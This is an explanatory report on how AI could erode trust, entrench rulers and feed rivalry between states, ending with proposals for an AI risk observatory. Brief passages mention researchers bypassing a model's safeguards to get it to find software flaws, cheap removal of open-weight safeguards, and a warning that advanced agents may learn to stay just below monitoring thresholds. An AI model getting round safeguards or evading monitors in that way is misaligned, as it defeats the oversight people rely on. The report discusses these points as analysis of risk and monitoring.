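Loss of public trust means fewer people believe an institution, such as a government, court or newspaper, is competent and honest. Authoritarian drift is the gradual weakening of the checks on a country's rulers. Observers can track it by asking, for example, whether the government obeys court rulings, whether journalists can criticise officials without punishment, whether people in power can lose an election and then leave office, and whom the state may watch and who has to approve the surveillance.

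Trust can fall for good reason. If ministers in the invented payments case had ignored warnings about the provider, citizens would be right to trust them less, and might vote them out. Trust can also rise as a country becomes less free, for example when censors keep scandals out of the news. Fear can also raise the trust people report in surveys. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly. When respondents said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their view of the party, estimated support was between 50 and 70 percent.

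### Persuasion by chatbot

AI could contribute to either problem by making it cheap to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

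Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Telling the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked better. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

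*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that the advantage came mainly from the volume of text it produced. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as a speaker's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up.

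Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why elections have changed little so far

Studies of real elections have found much less evidence of harm than the experiments might suggest. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of its cases, drawn from elections around the world, involved no intent to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election, though mainly because there were too few data on how voters reacted. Both studies predate the 2026 models and US midterm elections.

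Much of the difference comes from how many people the chatbot reaches. Suppose a campaign persuades 2 percent of voters to have a long political conversation with its chatbot, and each person's opinion shifts by 13 points. The electorate's average opinion then shifts by 0.26 points. Once the effect on each person has faded to 1.9 points, the average shift is about 0.04 points. Even these figures are on the high side, because the experiments paid their participants and people can change their opinion on one policy without changing their vote.

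A company whose chatbot people already consult would not have this problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and that the companies could decide which positions their models argue for. If 40 percent of voters had such conversations, the immediate shift would be 5.2 points. Besides counting deepfakes, an observer should therefore track how many people discuss politics with each chatbot and regularly test whether its answers favour one side.

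### Dismissing true evidence as fake

AI can also help politicians who never use it. Once voters know that AI can fabricate evidence, a politician caught in a real scandal can call the evidence fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, run in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians benefit from claiming that real scandals are false. Participants saw a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician and others saw the politician claim that the story was false. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

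Both versions raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In the first of these, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The claims mostly failed against video, except in an experiment just after the 2022 elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

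These results are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Claiming misinformation worked better for politicians than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues report only that it was "at least as effective" as a plain denial. Politicians could deny written stories long before AI. The claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media, so a politician can escape blame without a wider loss of trust showing up in surveys.

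The finding about video matters more for AI and is probably out of date. Participants believed video partly because it was hard to fake, and the last experiments were run in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. Repeating them every year would show whether video can still be used to hold politicians to account. It would also give an observer a measurement of one specific link, which is rare in this field.

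### Surveillance that strengthens rulers

The best evidence that AI helps rulers stay in power comes from Chinese data that predate ChatGPT. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied local police purchases of facial-recognition software. It combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with data on almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News (*How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*).

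Police purchases of the software rose in the quarter after unrest, and an increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. It is harder to show that the software then reduced unrest. The police bought most where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause the protests.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but not how much software the police already own. They first estimated which local conditions made unrest more likely, then checked whether those conditions had less effect where the police had more facial recognition. In standard deviations, their main result is roughly

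effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police stock of facial-recognition AI)

The effect is 0.92 with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation above average. Facial recognition bought by other government departments did not reduce the effect, which is evidence against the explanation that places with more AI were simply better governed.

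The estimate is imprecise and, in the basic version, statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, although it reaches the usual 5 percent level with some other controls. The data on incidents also come from news reports, which Chinese censors can suppress. But censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

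The purchases also fed a reinforcing loop. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Better software could then make the next purchase more useful to the police. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

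China was already authoritarian, so the study shows how AI can help entrench a regime, not how a democracy becomes less free. Police in a democracy might buy AI to reduce crime and use it under a judge's supervision. A rise in purchases is therefore a stronger warning sign if the rules on who may be watched are also being loosened.

### From lost income to authoritarian politics

Many accounts of cascading risk assume that people who lose work to AI will turn to authoritarian leaders. Research on earlier economic shocks partly supports this. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After financial crises, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by an average of 30 percent, equivalent to a party going from 10 to 13 percent of the vote. The study found no similar rise after ordinary recessions.

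Automation itself may increase support for the radical right. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found this effect in Western Europe. But robots mostly threatened factory workers, while the clearest changes linked to generative AI so far concern young people seeking office jobs, who may vote differently. *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (Margalit, 2019) argues that economic shocks can decide a close election but explain only a modest part of populist support.

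Votes for a radical party lead to authoritarian drift only if the party enters government and tries to weaken the courts or the press, and judges, legislators and voters fail to stop it. Nobody has measured this whole sequence for job losses caused by AI. Judging by past financial crises, a crash in AI investment might be more politically dangerous than a gradual loss of the same number of jobs, but those crises had other causes.

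### Measures of trust and freedom

Long-running surveys of trust are easy to misread. According to the Pew Research Center, about three-quarters of Americans said in 1958 that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, but only about a fifth have said so in recent years. Most of that decline happened decades before generative AI. Answers also depend on who is in power, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would have to survey the same people about a particular institution before and after an AI failure there, and compare them with people the failure did not affect.

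The most detailed ratings of political freedom come from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on questions such as how likely a legislature is to investigate government wrongdoing. V-Dem normally aims for at least five experts on each question that requires judgement.

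A statistical model then adjusts for how strict each expert is. If one expert rates three imaginary countries 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, the first is a point stricter, so the model treats the first expert's 2 for a real country as roughly equal to the second's 3. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings are erratic, and calculates an uncertainty range for each result. V-Dem combines the results into indices, including a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1.

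For 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. The most common tactic was government censorship of the media, which worsened in 32 of the 44. The United States had one of the steepest falls in overall score, from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In one year, its score for Congress's checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for the courts' checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. An observer needs these component scores to see where a country is changing.

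V-Dem released its ratings for 2025 in March 2026, so a law passed in January 2025 took 14 months to affect a published score. Experts reassess elections only in election years, so the American scores for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote. Some turning points take even longer to confirm. V-Dem needed the data for 2025 to conclude that Honduras's period of democratisation had ended in 2022.

V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so past scores can change. Anyone testing whether the ratings gave a useful warning would have to use the scores available at the time. None of the scores shows whether AI caused a decline, and much of the global decline began before generative AI existed.

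| Measure | Typical delay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of trust | Weeks to months | Distrust may be justified, and frightened people may lie |
| V-Dem's expert ratings | 3 to 14 months, longer for elections | Experts may share a bias |
| Defied court rulings, jailed journalists, postponed elections | Days to weeks | Misses subtler pressure |
| Police purchases of surveillance tools | Months, where governments publish contracts | Purchases may be lawful and useful |

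An observatory that recorded defied rulings and police purchases as they happened could give warning before the annual ratings do, though the false alarm rates for both signals are unknown. It would also have to limit the data it collects about individuals to avoid becoming a surveillance tool.

### Whether expert ratings overstate the decline

Adjusting for each expert's strictness does not help much if all the experts become stricter at once. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) compared expert ratings with objective indicators that need little judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections. They found little evidence in these indicators of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and suggest that gloomy news about democracy may have made experts harsher. They also consider whether leaders have switched to subtler methods, and accept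 that they cannot rule out a major decline visible only to human judgement.

Two replies defend the use of judgement. Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, argue that findings about backsliding depend heavily on how researchers define and measure democracy. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* presents the case of Freedom House, an American organisation that had recorded 17 consecutive years of global decline, and attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used. A ruler can win a fairly counted election after frightening most newspapers into silence, and a measure based on election results would miss that intimidation.

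*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* tries to settle the matter by predicting expert ratings from easily observed facts. The predicted scores decline, but later and less than some of the original indices. A shared bias among the experts is therefore plausible, but it would not account for the whole decline.

The size of the decline also depends on whether researchers weight countries by population. In V-Dem's data, the average country's score has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012. The population-weighted average has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, because populous countries such as India have become less democratic. Little and Meng's criticism concerns the global trend, so it does not show that the ratings of any one country are wrong.

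The dispute matters particularly for AI. Surveillance and persuasion are subtle methods that objective counts could miss, but experts who read alarming predictions about AI might also come to overestimate its effects. One partial safeguard would be to ask some experts to rate the same imaginary countries every year. Because those countries would not change, a fall in their scores would mean the experts had become stricter.

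### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

People may agree on what happened but disagree about whether it is a warning sign. In 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

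The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On this view, a military cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might alter or restrict, and elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how to defend the country. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation.

Critics see the designation as punishment for Anthropic's objections to surveillance. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

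Someone who shares the critics' view could record the designation as two signs of drift, an attack on free speech and an attempt to remove a limit on surveillance, while someone who accepts the government's argument could record it as a democracy keeping control of its armed forces. The court cases are also ambiguous. A company was able to challenge the government and sometimes win, but judges disagreed about how far to defer to the government on security.

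An observatory would find it hard to stay neutral here, especially if the government concerned paid for it. It could record the designation, the reasons given and each ruling without deciding at once what they mean, then look for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. The security argument would look stronger if the Pentagon applied the same standard to every supplier able to change its models, but retaliation would look more likely if it spared similar suppliers that had raised no objections.

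## Rivalry between states

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a government can safely let a company restrict its military's use of AI. Officials are likely to worry more about such limits when they think a rival state is catching up. Rivalry and other harms can then make each other worse. Chin includes geopolitical risk among six potentially catastrophic risks from AI.

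### How rivalry and other harms feed each other

A government that fears losing its lead has a reason to shorten safety tests, because a rival can use every week of testing to catch up. It also has a reason to keep its discoveries secret, which prevents outside researchers from checking them and leaves the rival to guess what the government can do.

Rivalry also changes how officials interpret accidents. Suppose a power company's network fails and its engineers still can't explain why after a day, and that such an unexplained failure is four times as likely after a foreign attack as after an ordinary fault. In a calm year, officials might start by putting the chance of a foreign attack at 5 percent, and the unexplained failure would raise that to about 17 percent. In a tense year they might start at 30 percent, and the same evidence would raise it to about 63 percent. The numbers are invented,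 but they show how the same failure could lead to an investigation in one year and retaliation in another. Retaliation would then make officials in both countries more suspicious of the next failure.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar loop in trade. Hostile economic measures reduce trust between governments, and governments are more willing to take them when they think international rules are weakening and they have less to lose.

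### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race in which developers trade safety for speed. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

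Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

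s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least *en*, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

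| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know where they stand. A team without this information has no special reason to gamble, but a team that knows it is weak does, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

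In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. Which of those two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capabilities and 67 percent if they know everyone's. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

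### Whether states behave like the teams

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including the assumptions that all teams are equally hostile to one another and that they settle immediately on their final safety levels. Other assumptions are more problematic when the teams are states.

The model assumes a single race with one winner. In practice, developers release new AI systems every few months, and followers can copy much of what the leaders do. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, competitors have less reason to take a large risk to come first. The model also treats each state as a single team, although a state contains companies that race each other and a government that can hold them back.

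The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, but some safety work makes a system more useful. An army, for example, has little use for an AI agent that ignores its orders. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A government that expected an accident to hurt mainly its rival might behave quite differently.

The model's result about information is the easiest to misuse because it concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions. Two governments that could verify each other's safety tests might agree not to cut them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way out of the race, and note that secrecy can damage the trust needed to reach them. The model therefore supports caution about publicising who is ahead, but gives little reason to oppose inspections.

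Nobody can measure μ or e for real states, so the percentages are not forecasts. The claim that close races between hostile competitors are dangerous is more useful, because it can at least be compared with what governments do.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after releasing them.

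Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

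This order is weak evidence of worsening relations with China, although states often use export controls against rivals. It also applied to citizens of allied countries, and an American company's report prompted it. The government's motive is also disputed. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, found it hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company it disliked.

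The order also doesn't fit the race model well, because the government slowed a leading domestic developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Rivalry is easier to see in the objections to the order. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives had asked the government to lift it, arguing that Chinese models were "only months behind". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. In the model's terms, these critics thought the American lead was too small for so much caution. If these objections reflect the pressure on governments,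 American restrictions should loosen as Chinese models get closer. We can't test that prediction with one order that lasted 18 days and ended after the company had changed its safeguards.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs think AI models could be harder to remove, since companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

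The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, including for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

These cases show that American companies depend on technology from a rival state, but not how common this is, and the chairs concede that much of the use is hard to track. The dependence also doesn't prove hostile intent. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees' announcement from the House Select Committee on China, presents adoption as a Chinese strategy. This claim has some basis, since China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence",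 but cheap, capable models would attract customers even without a strategy.

The comparison with Huawei also omits an advantage of open-weight models. A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, although it could withhold the next version. The June order cut off Fable 5's customers everywhere within hours. A company in Germany or Brazil might reasonably conclude that a downloaded Chinese model was more dependable. American controls would then increase the world's dependence on China, which could lead to demands for more controls. Nobody seems to have measured whether the June order had this effect.

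The chairs have better evidence about cyberattacks. They report that in September an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as the American model Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls have to work at other points.

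The chairs also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to press accounts they cite, the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tool was open-source, so its origin does not show who the attacker was. But in a tense period, officials could easily mistake such an attack for one by China.

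### The dispute over cryptography research

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had informed the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

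VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back two days later on reports that it had asked for a pause. Exactly what the agency requested is therefore still in dispute.

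The case shows that rivalry can be a reason either to slow research or to continue it. Doing less research leaves less for China to steal, but if Chinese researchers might make the same discoveries themselves, stopping would only delay the defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI leaned towards the second view, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". Which argument is stronger depends on how close Chinese researchers are to making the same discoveries, and none of the public accounts shows that they have found or stolen the weaknesses.

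As with the PHP flaws, a public warning can help attackers, but banks and hospitals need one before they will pay to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Announcing the weaknesses while withholding the methods was a sensible compromise, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger.

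### Possible warning signs

The events of 2026 suggest four things to watch. Their hit rates and false alarm rates for crises involving AI are unknown.

| Possible sign | Before a crisis or part of it? | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Before shortages and retaliation, but often after relations have worsened | The reason may be domestic, as it seems to have been in June |
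| Military purchases of AI | Often years before | Most armies modernise without going to war |
| Suspended contacts | Usually part of it | Governments sometimes break off talks only to show displeasure |
| Secrecy about capabilities | Possibly months before | Companies also keep secrets from commercial rivals |

An observer can learn more from a sequence of export controls than from a single one. If one country restricts chips and another responds by restricting rare earths, the observer can record how long the response took and how many industries it affected. If successive responses came faster and affected more industries, that would suggest the cycle of retaliation was getting stronger.

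Military purchases give the earliest warning of war, but also the least precise. If every major power buys more AI every year, total spending will rise whether or not a war is coming. A change in what armies buy, such as a first large order for weapons that fire without human approval, would be more informative than a change in how much they spend.

The suspension of military contacts is a late warning sign of a crisis between states. China broke off several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the event that caused the crisis, a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House. A suspension could still be a warning sign of a second crisis, because officials who can't call their counterparts have fewer ways to find out whether an incident was an accident.

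Secrecy could be the most valuable sign, but outsiders would struggle to see it. VandeHei reports that the government and the AI companies had been discussing the cryptography findings since the summer, months before the public heard of them. The government has also not published its framework for reviewing new models, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments. Rival states would have even less reason to share such information with an observatory.

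### What the World Economic Forum's survey ranks

Opinion surveys can fill some of these gaps. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey of global risks, "geoeconomic confrontation", which covers the use of tools such as tariffs and sanctions against other countries, ranked first for the immediate future and over two years. It rose eight places on the two-year list from the previous survey. Armed conflict involving states ranked second for the immediate future and fifth over two years.

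Such rankings are weak evidence of danger. A risk can move up because respondents worry less about the others, and its rank doesn't show how likely they think it is. Respondents also follow much of the same news, so their agreement may reflect a few prominent events. A year of headlines about tariffs could produce a rise of eight places even if a serious confrontation had become no more likely. The rankings do reveal expectations, which matter because a government that expects confrontation may prepare for it and alarm its rivals.

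The same report contains a more solid indicator, the number of cases governments bring to the World Trade Organization's dispute system. That number is now about a third of what it was before the system's appeals body stopped working in 2019. An observatory could count these cases every year to track this kind of slow stress. But the appeals body stopped working three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the decline.

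## What an AI risk observatory would do

An AI risk observatory would combine data from different organisations and explain to decision-makers what the data mean. For example, security firms have data on cyberattacks, payroll companies have data on hiring, and governments know what their armies buy. A body may be called an observatory without doing this. The European Commission describes its European AI Observatory as an initiative "to monitor and boost the uptake of AI", and *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) analyses the annual reports of British companies.

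### The Global AI Observatory

The fullest proposal is by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They propose six functions:

- *An incident database* would hold standardised reports from around the world. Each would describe what happened, what the AI system was for, and how its developer had trained and tested it.
- *A registry of important systems* would cover those that affect the most people, take up the most of their time or have the most at stake. Ideally, it would also set rules for giving outsiders access to the models.
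- *Shared data on the industry* would include spending, locations and uses. Many sources existed in 2023, but nobody had brought them together in an accessible form.
- *Working groups on social effects* would gather data and make forecasts on topics such as jobs, education, the media and health care.
- *Policy options* would include model laws that governments could adapt.
- *An annual report* would contain predictions and scenarios, mainly about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

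*The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, omits the industry data and the policy options. Both versions propose that GAIO concentrate on facts and let governments decide what should be done. That would be easier for a body that did not also draft laws.

### What it takes from the climate panel

The model for GAIO is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. As at the IPCC, member organisations would nominate the experts, scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide what to do about the findings. Mulgan and colleagues hope this structure would give GAIO legitimacy similar to the IPCC's.

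GAIO would differ from the IPCC mainly in speed. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, whereas GAIO would assess new developments quickly, with contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. Mulgan and colleagues do not explain which parts of the IPCC's process they would shorten. The IPCC is slow partly because experts review its drafts several times and governments approve the main summary line by line. Those steps also make it hard for governments to disown the result, so a faster body might lose some of the legitimacy that the IPCC model is supposed to provide.

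The IPCC assesses published research, but companies hold much of the information GAIO would need. Mulgan and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the best-known American scheme, pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. GAIO could not impose penalties, so it would need another source of money for rewards. It would also depend on national laws to protect informants.

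The UN has since created a panel of 40 scientists that is closer to the IPCC than to GAIO. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research, publishes one report a year and updates the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended that working groups also publish every six months and issue extra reports on urgent topics. Even that schedule would be far too slow for a payments outage. The panel is also not allowed to cover military uses of AI, so it could not track military purchases as a sign of rivalry between states.

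### Which functions would detect a cascade

None of GAIO's six functions is designed specifically to find harm spreading between domains. The incident database comes closest, because its reports would include consequences. But a report on the hypothetical payments attack would probably come from someone who knew about the outage but not about a driver at another firm who fell behind on rent. The driver's landlord would have no reason to report late rent as an AI incident. To connect the outage to the late rent, the database would need links between entries, data on harms that don't seem to involve AI, and staff assigned to look for connections.

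The registry could help people anticipate a common-cause failure if it recorded which model each system used. But the payments provider's main software might not be in the registry if it did not use AI, however many firms depended on it.

The working groups would study effects on society, but each would have its own topic. Mulgan and colleagues' examples do not include cybersecurity, finance or relations between states. One of their proposed measures would cross domains by tracking how AI-driven social media affects political polarisation. In a longer essay, Mulgan and Siddarth picture AI governance as a cube whose axes are harms, domains and responses. One cell might combine distrust, policing and legal liability. The cube helps find harms that nobody is dealing with, but it does not represent harm that moves from one cell to another.

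The annual report could describe possible cascades in its scenarios and trace slow ones after the fact, but its forecasts would be less dependable. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many AI harms, and that governments should therefore also reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm spreads. Even if nobody could estimate the chance of an attack on a payment provider, an observatory could help by listing the firms that would lose card payments if that provider failed.

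### Rival designs

The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), written with the engineering association IEEE, makes GAIO one of five parts of a larger system. Another part would promote compliance with global standards and have limited enforcement powers. The other three would identify widely accepted standards, certify AI systems and develop technical tools for auditing them. GAIO would update its reports as close to real time as possible and keep four registries, covering incidents, new applications, the history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. It would be faster and more technical than the observatory Mulgan and colleagues describe. But its reports would mainly cover AI systems and whether they meet standards, so they might contain little about jobs or trust. The Carnegie Council concedes that the framework leaves "countless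 questions" open, including how to keep such bodies neutral.

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a narrower body. It would assess what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what dangers to safety and security follow, leaving other issues to other organisations. It would protect companies' intellectual property to encourage them to share detailed information. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one of the proposal's seven authors, which may help explain the attention to companies' concerns. Such a panel might learn early that a new model could break into payment systems, but it would be poorly placed to track the later effects on wages and politics.

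More recent proposals focus on AI agents. The Marconi Society's *Emerging AI and Convergence Risks* says that no global "AI observatory" monitors how agents interact at scale. Its example is a cascade in which AI traders drain money from weaker currencies and destabilise developing economies, although nobody designed them to do so. The Marconi Society doesn't describe how the observatory would work.

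*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether agents concentrate in particular markets or at particular times, how closely their actions correlate, and early signs of stress in payment systems. It leaves the thresholds for these measures to future risk models for each sector. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracing how agents depend on one another to find those that many others rely on. It also warns that advanced agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold.

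The data for this monitoring are hard to collect. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out that recording everything agents do would be impractically expensive, and that the records are scattered among organisations that do not share them. Network security teams save money by recording perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Such samples can be used to estimate totals, but they break up chains of events. If a company records a random 1 in 1,000 messages between agents, it will capture both of two consecutive messages only once in a million cases. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording agents' actions. If that format also gave each chain of actions its own number, companies could record one complete chain in 1,000 for about the same cost.

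### What each institution can see and compel

These designs borrow from several kinds of institution, which differ in their information and powers.

| Institution | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Harm that someone has noticed and reported | Nothing |
| Safety institute | The abilities of models that developers let it test | Usually nothing |
| Regulator | Records of the firms it supervises | Reports, changes and often fines |
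| Scientific panel | Published research | Nothing |
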